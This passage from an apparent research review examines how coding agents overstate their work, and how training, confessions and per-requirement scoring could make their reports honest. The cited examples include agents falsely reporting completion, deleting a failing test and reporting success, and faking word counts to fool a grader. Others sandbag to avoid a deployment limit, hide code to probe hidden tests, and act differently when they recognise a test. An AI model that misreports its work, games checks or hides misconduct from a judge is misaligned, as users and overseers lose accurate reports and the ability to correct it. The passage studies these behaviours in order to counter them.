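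These rates come from jobs that the researchers deliberately made demanding, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the jobs mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Five jobs are too few to estimate a rate for agent work in general.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have produced the behaviour, though they tested neither. A grader that can't verify the work may score a report that claims completeness higher than one that admits a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. In both cases, the reward didn't depend on whether the report matched the work.

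### Reports from real projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary work in SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They checked 435 randomly sampled reports against the agents' own records. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the agent's evidence, and 57 of those had three or more such claims. Their claim-level results imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful.

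To learn what agents get wrong, the researchers also collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work achieved. Another 13% misreported something the agent had observed, such as a count or a test result, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8% credited work or information to the wrong source, component or version. Users can challenge only what they notice, so errors that are hard for them to spot may be more common than these figures suggest.

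When agents wrote misleading reports, they usually described work they had really done. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and almost 13 minutes of agent time, although the median time was under six minutes.

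Reports also leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,851 real sessions and found that reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out actions isn't a fault in itself, since readers rarely want to see every command, and the share mentioned was no lower in sessions that later needed human correction. More worryingly, the further an agent's work departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A user who reads such a report learns least about the changes of direction, which a reviewer would most want to check.

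A third study of real sessions found far lower rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to look for overselling in about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from coding agents used at the research organisation Transluce. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. In one session, an agent converting a set of integration tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then reported the tests as converted, with a green tick.

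### What system cards measure

AI companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an evaluation in which the model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

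This improvement has not continued steadily in later models. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often goes along with instructions to assert things it knows to be false. The headings of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 has separate sections on honesty and on impossible tasks. Impossible tasks are a useful test of reporting because any claim to have fully completed one is false.

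Good results on such tests may not carry over to daily use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often behaved much worse in practice than he expected from their system cards. One possible reason is that models recognise tests. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it believed it was being tested and that this belief affected its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic said little about the size or direction of the effect.

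### Why the rates range from 0.1% to 80%

| Source | Cases examined | What counts as a bad report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews | False claim of a full review, or no mention of the gap | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All file reviews | The same | 54.6% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Reports in SWE-chat | Any false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Digital Applied, on Fable 5 | Summaries of a failed coding session | Dishonest summary | 4.6% |
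| Zhang | SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Transluce's sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |

Much of the spread in these rates comes from differences in how the studies define a bad report. Two of the rates, 37.2% and 1.8%, come from the same collection of sessions. Yang, He and colleagues counted a report as bad if a single claim went beyond the evidence. Zhang counted a session as severe only if the overselling was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. An agent that wrongly reports 14 to-do items instead of 10 would meet Yang, He and colleagues' definition but not Zhang's.

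How often a model misreports its work also depends on the situation. Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary in 4.6% of the tests in Anthropic's card, but 75% of its incomplete file reviews were misleading. In Anthropic's test, the session contains test failures that the model can mention. An agent that skips a file gets no error message, so it has to keep track of what it hasn't done. This probably explains part of the difference, although the two evaluations differ in other ways.

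The same behaviour can look common or rare depending on the unit used to count it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports some unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which are single responses from the model. If a session had 200 responses, a rate of 0.01% could mean an incident in 2% of sessions. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of all misaligned behaviour, not 23% of sessions. That share could rise simply because other kinds of misaligned behaviour became less common.

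### One probability for each requirement

Training can penalise misleading reports on partial work if it scores the parts separately. The developer splits the task into requirements, the agent states a probability that each one is met, and hidden checks settle each answer. The score is the average squared error, which is the Brier score applied to requirements instead of whole tasks:

Score = (1/K) × Σ (qₖ − yₖ)²

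K is the number of requirements, qₖ is the stated probability that requirement k is met, and yₖ is 1 if it is met and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose an agent has to make five improvements to Open Library's search and completes three. The table compares two reports it could give.

| Requirement | Met | Report A | Squared error | Report B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the missing identifier | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
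| Filter by language | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Sort by date | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Export the results | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Keep old links working | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Average | 60% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Both reports imply that the job is 70% complete, when the true figure is 60%. A score based on that fraction alone would give both a squared error of 0.01. Scoring each requirement separately gives an error of 0.10 for Report A and 0.25 for Report B. A reviewer can also see from Report A that the export feature should be checked first and the old links next, while Report B gives no reason to start with any one requirement.

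Errors can even cancel out completely in the fraction. An agent that was certain that the identifier, the export and the old links worked, and that the other two features didn't, would imply that exactly 60% of the requirements were met. It would get a perfect score on the fraction despite being wrong about four of the five requirements, which would give it an error of 0.80 when scored by requirement.

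Each squared error depends on only one of the stated probabilities. The agent therefore gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually assigns to meeting each requirement, even if the requirements tend to succeed or fail together.

### Weights and connected requirements

Some requirements matter more than others, so a developer may want a weighted average:

Score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − yₖ)² / Σ wₖ

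If keeping old links working counts four times as much as each of the other requirements, Report A's error rises from 0.10 to 0.20, because its worst estimate was for the most important requirement. An agent still gets the best average score by reporting honest probabilities, as long as the developer fixes the weights in advance.

The weights must not depend on the outcome. Suppose a developer triples the penalty when a requirement turns out to be unmet, to discourage false claims of completion. An agent with a 70% chance of having met the requirement would score best on average by stating about 44%. Its reports would contain fewer false claims, but a reviewer would waste time checking work that was probably fine.

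The reward for the work has to match the scoring of the report. Suppose each of the five requirements has an independent 60% chance of being met, and the developer subtracts the average squared error from a reward for the work. If the work earns 1 only when all five requirements are met, an honest agent gets on average

0.6⁵ − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16

An agent that submits nothing and states 0 for every requirement gets 0. Deliberate failure therefore scores higher than an honest attempt, even though the report has the same weight that was safe for a single confidence. With five equally difficult requirements, this happens whenever each has less than about a 72% chance of being met. The problem disappears if the work is also scored by requirement, because an honest attempt then averages 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. A developer who wants to keep the all-or-nothing reward has to give the report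 less weight.

Requirements often share a cause of failure. If the search page crashes, all five improvements fail, and the score counts one mistake five times. That run provides much less evidence about the agent's judgement than it would if the five requirements could fail independently.

The separate probabilities also don't show how likely the whole job is to succeed. If an agent gives each of five requirements a 90% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met could be from 50% to 90%, and it is about 59% if they are independent. Someone deciding whether to release the software needs this overall probability, so the agent should state it as well, and the developer should score it separately.

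When one requirement applies only if another is met, the developer can ask the agent a conditional question, such as whether the exported file has the right columns if the export works. Scoring the answer only when the export works avoids penalising the same failure twice. But the agent can then escape being scored on the question by breaking the export, so the developer needs to reward correct columns enough to make attempting them worthwhile.

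### Omissions, vague claims and convenient lists

If an omitted requirement carries no penalty, an agent can improve its score by leaving out any requirement it doubts it met. The developer could treat a missing answer as a stated 50% chance of success, but the penalty would then be 0.25, barely more than the 0.24 an agent should expect if it honestly reports a 60% chance. Treating a missing answer as a stated 100% chance works better, because the same agent's expected penalty for omitting the requirement rises to 0.40, so it does better by stating its doubt. This rule also fits how people read reports, since users tend to assume there is no gap if none is mentioned.

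Vague wording causes a similar problem. In one of Yang, He and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it. A grader can't tell whether "should" means 60% or 95%, and an agent could learn wording that sounds confident to users but lets it deny having promised anything. Asking the agent for a probability removes this ambiguity.

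*MCAIR* (2026) defines a report as unfaithful if it states or strongly implies that the task is complete and the record of the run doesn't support this, so vague wording can count as unfaithful too. Overly cautious reports don't count, so a reward based on this definition would favour an agent that called all its work unfinished. Scoring the report on each requirement separately penalises that agent for every finished part it called unfinished.

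The requirements also need precise wording. "Search works" is too vague to check, but a test can show whether the language filter returns only books in the chosen language.

An agent that writes its own list of requirements can choose easy ones. Suppose the agent behind Report A adds ten trivial items, such as having created a file or imported a library, and correctly gives each a probability of 1. Its average error falls from 0.10 to 0.03, although the report contains no new information about the search features. The agent could also leave the export off the list.

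The developer can prevent this by writing the list before the run, or by having a separate model derive it from the user's request. If the agent needs to break a requirement into smaller parts, the parts should share the original weight. Agents can still usefully report work that nobody listed, such as a bug they noticed, but those items shouldn't count towards the average.

### Checks for parts of a job

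Scoring by requirement needs a separate label for each part, and some benchmarks already produce them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, built 46 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific computing and games, each with its own set of graded subtasks. After a run ends, a program inspects the files, test results and running services the agent has left behind. It scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and combines the scores:

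R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

Here rₖ is the score for subtask k. The weights are equal by default, with extra weight on the final goal where necessary. Agents can see some simple checks, but most of the credit depends on hidden checks that use harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. The same arrangement would suit self-assessment, which also needs checks the agent can't run.

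Some subtasks are pass or fail, while others give partial scores, for example when a reproduced measurement is close to the target but outside the tolerance. For these, the developer should ask the agent for the probability that its result falls within the tolerance, so that an answer of 0.5 can't be read as "half right".

Seventeen models each tried all 46 tasks. Only 50 of the 782 runs scored at least 0.95, the benchmark's threshold for a pass, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress, but a pass-or-fail label would not distinguish them from runs that achieved nothing.

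Most unresolved runs ended because the agent ran out of time, but in 124 runs the agent stopped on its own before the time limit without having passed. Li and colleagues call such a run a false finish if it scored at least 0.75, and they found 14. Half of these came from one task, on which seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. The task may contain a trap that most agents miss, or a check that is stricter than the instructions.

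Li and colleagues conclude that agents overestimate how much they have completed. That seems likely, but an agent can stop without claiming to be finished. An agent that stopped with a score of 0.9 and named the failing part would have reported its work accurately, and the scores alone can't distinguish it from one that claimed to be finished. Asking each agent, when it stops, for the probability that each subtask succeeded would distinguish the two.

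Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, obtain labels during the run as well. Their method repeats the task's acceptance checks after every turn, meaning each round of tool use, and defines progress Φ as the fraction that pass. The reward for a turn is

rₜ = c × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with c set to 0.5. In one example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm to an earlier time and turn off two other alarms, labelled Gym and Work. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. Another changes the time and turns off Gym but forgets Work. Both fail, so ordinary training treats them alike. With ProCredit, the second attempt earns about 0.17 for each of its two useful turns, and the first earns nothing for its declaration.

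The method improved the work itself. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated phone apps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method that used only final outcomes. For a 35-billion-parameter model, the two scores were nearly equal, at 78.7% and 78.5%. Adding final progress to an attempt's overall score brought no consistent gain, so the benefit came from crediting the turn that made the progress.

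Ma, Zhu and colleagues didn't reward reports, but their labels would be well suited to checking progress updates during a long run. If an agent writes after turn 12 that the wake-up alarm is set, the checks from turn 12 show whether that was true at the time, even if a later action undoes it. ProCredit measures progress only with checks that fail at the start, so breaking something that already worked doesn't lower the measured progress. A progress update should report that damage too, so a developer would have to add checks for things that worked at the start.

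### "I did this" and "this works"

Tests can show whether the language filter works, but not whether an agent read every file. An agent may read everything and find nothing, or skip half the files and still find the main defect. Checking a claim about what the agent did requires the record of the run. The following cases from Yang, He and colleagues' study show how easy it is to confuse claims about the result with claims about what the agent did.

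| Agent's claim | What had happened | What would settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It had updated seven places in the interface | In one of them, it had added the supporting code but not the visible change | The record of its edits |
| The code check was "all clean" | It had hidden most of the check's output, and what remained showed only that the check had run | The full output |
| The new version was "deployed and healthy" | The healthy result belonged to an older version | The record of which version was running, then a health check |
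| A database fix ensured that the tables existed | It had added the right calls, but the routine they used discarded every command | A test that looks for the tables |

"Deployed and healthy" makes two kinds of claim, which a grader should score separately. The grader can check records to see whether the new version was running, but needs a test of that version to tell whether it was healthy. Even if a valid health check passes, the agent's report can be wrong because the check ran on something other than the new version.

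It makes sense for an agent to give a probability that its work succeeds, because it can't see the hidden tests. A probability makes less sense for a claim like "I read all the files". The agent can check that claim against its own record, so it should get it right, and a fixed penalty for each false statement may be enough. Work that the agent handed to others is an exception. Smyth and colleagues note Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If a subagent was assigned the reading and the agent hasn't verified it, the accurate report is that the subagent claims to have read the files.

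Checking reports against long records takes people a lot of time, so Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the record. On 2,356 human-labelled claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of the improvement may come from FaithDetector's instructions, which follow categories the researchers developed themselves.

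FaithDetector correctly flagged a report that claimed "infinite scroll" for a page that had a "Load more" button. It also raised a false alarm about an agent's report that installing some packages had created a particular file. The file had been absent before, and the installer normally creates it, so the human annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector rejected it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. If a developer used these verdicts as a training reward, agents could learn to run a confirming command after every routine step and to write the kinds of false claim that make up the 13% FaithDetector misses.

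## Rewarding the report separately from the work

A developer who wants accurate reports has to decide how much an admission of failure should reduce the agent's reward. RLCR and similar formulas add the reward for the agent's statement about its work to the reward for the work itself, and the developer uses the total to train the agent on the whole response. Alternatively, the developer can ask for the report as a second output, score it only for honesty, and keep anything the agent admits there from lowering its reward for the work.

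### How training discourages admissions

Separating the rewards matters most when one grader reads both the work and the report. Suppose an agent gets its patch to pass by writing code that recognises the test inputs, and the grader misses this half the time. The agent earns 0.5 on average if it keeps quiet and 0 if it admits what it did. With separate rewards, it earns the same average of 0.5 for its work whatever it admits, so honesty affects only the reward for the report.

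Training an agent on hidden test results can make it less likely to admit failure, even though the tests don't evaluate its report. When some attempts at a task pass and others fail, the training update makes everything in the failed attempts less likely, including accurate sentences such as "the identifier is still missing". Successful attempts contain no such sentences, so reinforcing them doesn't offset this effect.

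*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that this side effect worked against admissions of failure in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the report from the side effect raised the share of failures the model admitted by 19 percentage points on average.

Rewarding only the task also left honesty largely to chance. Feng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on the same kind of number puzzle, starting from a version that already admitted many failures. The share of puzzles solved ended between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even changing how the hardware grouped its calculations, which alters only rounding errors, produced rates from 19% to 85%. Shielding the report did not reliably narrow this spread. (Smaller experiments with two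 other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large one.)

Rewarding a model directly for admitting failure can make it do so more often, but only if it still admits failure some of the time. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that no longer appears in any attempt, so a developer should add the reward before task training has removed the behaviour.

### OpenAI's confessions

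OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the best-known test of separate rewards. After the model has answered, a system message, which is an instruction from the developer, asks it for a confession. The confession has to contain:

- every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, including implied ones
- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
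- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model judges whether the confession's list is complete, its analysis is accurate and its uncertainties are covered. It doesn't need a label showing whether the answer really complied. Its score applies only to the confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it earned by misbehaving.

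In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model got the lengths wrong but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an objective and said it had not met them.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a leading model at the time, with relatively little data and computation. It added confession requests to ordinary training tasks instead of relying on special tests of honesty. It then tested the model on unfamiliar tasks meant to provoke cheating, made-up facts, disobeyed instructions and scheming.

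On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. This is a share of all responses, so it doesn't show how often the model confesses when it misbehaves. The model would have left one case in ten unconfessed if it misbehaved in 44% of responses, but half of them if it misbehaved in 8.8%. More usefully, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations. Anyone relying on confessions to find problems could still miss up to half of the misbehaviour in those 11.

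GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training. Barak and colleagues compared its confessions before and after a newer training run. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved properly, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report that it had failed a specific objective and less likely to report that it was unsure.

Confessions got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately performing poorly). The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most cases where its confession missed the sandbagging, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not doing so to stay under the limit. Confessions may therefore reveal what a model did better than they reveal why it did it.

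Nearly all the other missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Unnoticed mistakes seriously limit how useful confessions are for coding agents, which often believe their failed patches work. For example, the agent that edited the wrong list in the Open Library bug wouldn't have confessed, because it didn't know it had made a mistake.

### Learning to admit mistakes

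Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, taught honesty through imitation instead of a reward. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a school-level question, correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly.

They tested the model on four long tasks, each with instructions to pursue an objective and keep it secret. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors while choosing only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28%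 and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The effect depended on training the model both to make the mistakes and to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit them, detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task.

Another of their experiments is directly relevant to using hidden tests as labels. They chose hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, mostly failed to make it more honest about hidden objectives. Training it to call them true worked much better. If the same holds for coding agents, penalising an agent for failures it couldn't have recognised may improve its calibration without making it more honest elsewhere. Coding tasks are very different from short factual questions, but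 the result is a reason to measure calibration and honesty separately.

The hidden objectives also came from the prompt, so the model had to disobey an instruction to admit them. Fine-tuning reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues doubt that this drop is the main reason the model confessed, but it probably contributed.

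### More honest or more thorough?

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that the OpenAI study shows an improvement in honesty. The training tasks gave the model no particular reason to lie in its confessions, and it already confessed well before training. Gabriel Wu, a co-author of the study, checked the untrained model's errors and found no intentional omissions. Marks therefore suspects that training mostly made the confessions more thorough. More thorough confessions are useful, but they wouldn't show that the method works on a model that is trying to hide something.

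Wu replies that the model didn't simply learn to please its judge, because the evaluations asked a different judge about specific misbehaviour. Wu also accepts that longer confessions might contain more sentences that sound like admissions. False confessions rose slightly on some evaluations.

Marks concludes more generally that honesty training helps in new situations only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied. Marks bases this on Li's results and a 2025 study by Marks's own group at Anthropic. In that study, such training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings, three of which used models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie. But setting aside a special section of the output for honest statements worked no better than training the model to be honest in general, and the model told the same lies there. Marks still thinks a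 separate honest output should be possible.

A report written alongside an answer can leave out the same problems as the answer. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6-sol 100 invented work logs in which a database query had never returned, then asked a question that only this query could answer. The model, which had no special training for the task, had to include a structured record of anything unresolved with its answer. The answer didn't mention the missing result in 70 cases, and the record didn't mention it in any of those cases either. Yet when Rocchia asked directly whether any results were missing, the model answered yes every time. Replacing the request for a record with "Be honest in your response" reduced the omissions to 9. The study covered only one scenario, and its comparison between records and answers was exploratory,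 but it suggests that a developer should ask for the report after the work is finished and train it separately, as OpenAI did.

### Whether honesty is easier to reward

A model can fool the judge with its confession, just as it can with its answer. Barak and colleagues argue that training should still favor honesty because it is the easiest way to earn the confession's reward. Suppose a genuine solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But if the model admits the trick, it can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can easily confirm it. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more than denying it.

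OpenAI tested this on the word-count task by using the same weak judge for the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, so the judge caught fewer and fewer sentences of the wrong length. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures.

This is the best evidence for the argument, but OpenAI didn't train a comparison model on the same task without the confession reward. Barak expects that such a model's confessions would not have improved. Marks thinks they might have, because a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it. Running the comparison would show how much the reward contributed.

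The argument also depends on misconduct that is easy to explain. An honest confession earns more only if

chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that the judge accepts a false denial

Suppose an agent has subtly weakened a test. The judge would notice this only 2% of the time, so it would accept a denial 98% of the time. If the judge also misunderstands one in ten accurate explanations, it would accept an admission only 90% of the time, and the agent would do better by denying the change. The agent could also confess to a few trivial faults to look candid. A developer can counter these tactics with a stronger judge or a bonus for serious admissions that prove accurate. Hidden tests and records of the run would also help, because they make a false denial less likely to succeed.

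*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers some support for comparing the chances of success in this way. In its experiments, a model earned reward for claiming that a statement was provable or a program correct, even when the claim was false. Models that were better at producing machine-checkable proof bluffed less.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also learn to be honest only where it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking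 a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders were said to reward completion | Broke the promise when graders were said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. This is partly good news for confessions, because a model like this should confess honestly as long as it believes that confessions are rewarded only for honesty, which is what separate rewards teach it.

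But its honesty would depend on that belief. If it concluded that nobody was scoring a confession, or that users preferred good news, it might stop confessing. Tests of confessions might not reveal this, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a test can behave as an honest one would. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only teach such a model what graders reward in particular situations. The 87% isn't an estimate of how often released models would lie, because those models also get safety training, which these versions of o3 lacked.

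### Effects on the work

Scoring the confession separately doesn't improve the work. In OpenAI's word-count test, the model kept cheating in its answers while admitting it. A developer can use the confessions to find and repair weak graders, but taking reward away from an attempt because the model confessed would again give it an incentive to hide the problem.

Scoring the report separately also doesn't fully protect the work, because the same parameters produce both. Li and colleagues found a drop in following developers' instructions, but no significant loss on three difficult question sets. They also tried leaving the working model unchanged and using the fine-tuned copy only to answer questions about the working model's finished runs. In this setup, the copy detected hidden objectives slightly less well and revealed noticeably fewer details, but still did far better than the original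 model.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to report honestly on the model's work. The adapter is switched off while the model works, so training it can't change the work, however cautious the reports become.

### What a confession adds to a probability

Confessions can reveal faults that a stated probability of success would not. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. An agent that succeeds at this can accurately predict that it will pass, but the user would learn that it had cheated only from an honest confession. The agent could also confess to breaking an instruction that no test checks.

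A probability is more useful than a confession when the agent doesn't know what is wrong. Suppose 30% of the patches that pass an agent's own tests fail the hidden tests, and the agent can't tell which ones. An honest confession would report no fault in any of them, but a calibrated agent would give each a 0.7 probability of passing. Developers can also score a probability against the hidden test results with a proper scoring rule, whereas a confession's score depends on what the judge believes. They would do well to ask for both and score them separately.

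Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is an alternative to using confessions. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession, the reasoning or both. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. The tests were mostly about whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions also follow a fixed format, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

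OpenAI described the method as a proof of concept and planned to test it at a larger scale. It doesn't appear to have announced that any released model uses the method.

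## What calibration training does for people

Psychologists have been trying since at least the 1950s to teach people how far to trust their own answers. Their methods resemble those for training models. People answer questions that have known answers, state how likely they are to be right, and get feedback on how their estimates compare with their results. They quickly learn to lower estimates that are too high, but improve much more slowly at telling which of their answers are wrong.

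### Quick gains that spread unevenly

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Stone and Opel (2000) report in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that after each session, participants received a graph of their confidence against their success rate, their Brier score, and measures of calibration and overconfidence. A researcher then discussed the results with them for 5 to 10 minutes.

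Calibration improved considerably, with almost all of the gain coming after the first round of feedback, but discrimination did not. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

Three to twelve months later, 15 of the trained people took a new test of 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), by the same two researchers, compares these 15 with 12 untrained people and eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence.

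| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus success rate | +6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Calibration error (the Brier score's reliability term) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row divides the difference in confidence between easy and hard questions by the difference in success rate, so the ideal value is 1. Trained people had kept their lower confidence, but they adjusted it to difficulty no better than untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test happened to be about as hard as the questions they had trained on. All eight experts had overcorrected and were underconfident.

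Hathidara's household agent improved its discrimination mostly by learning to recognise which tasks it would fail. The trained people lacked this sensitivity to difficulty.

### Separate lessons for calibration and discrimination

Stone and Opel tested whether one kind of training could improve both calibration and discrimination. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, one group received personal calibration graphs and a few minutes of advice, another heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third received neither. All three groups then judged 100 new slides. A higher resolution score means better discrimination.

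| Training | Correct, hard slides | Resolution, hard slides | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph | 56% → 58% | 0.048 → 0.039 | 19 → 11 points | 4 → −2 points |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 0.054 → 0.092 | 18 → 18 points | 4 → 11 points |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 0.055 → 0.056 | 19 → 17 points | 5 → 2 points |

The graph made students less confident without helping them tell the periods apart. The lecture did help them do that, but on easy slides their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. A coding agent may also need both kinds of training. It can learn from its overall success rate to lower its estimates, but to pick out a bad patch it has to know what makes patches fail. Hidden tests can help it learn this because they give a result for each patch, whereas the calibration graph only summarised a student's answers.

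Training that only lowers people's confidence can look like it improves their judgement if they all start out overconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The analysts answered true-or-false questions about city populations and also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

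The analysts' ranges contained the right figure only about 56% of the time, averaged over both tests, but became much better calibrated after the course. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident from the start, and the course made this worse. Improvement on one task didn't predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident. It included many warnings about overconfidence and an exercise in imagining why an answer was wrong, which encouraged this effect. A developer can check whether training does the same to an agent by including tasks where the agent starts out underconfident.

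### A disputed gain in discrimination

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019), Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues used a reward much like those for models. In eight training sessions of 270 trials, people chose the brighter of two images and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep them about 75% correct. One group of 29 earned points for accurate confidence, scored on each trial as one minus the squared error. A control group of 32 earned points for the difficulty level they reached.

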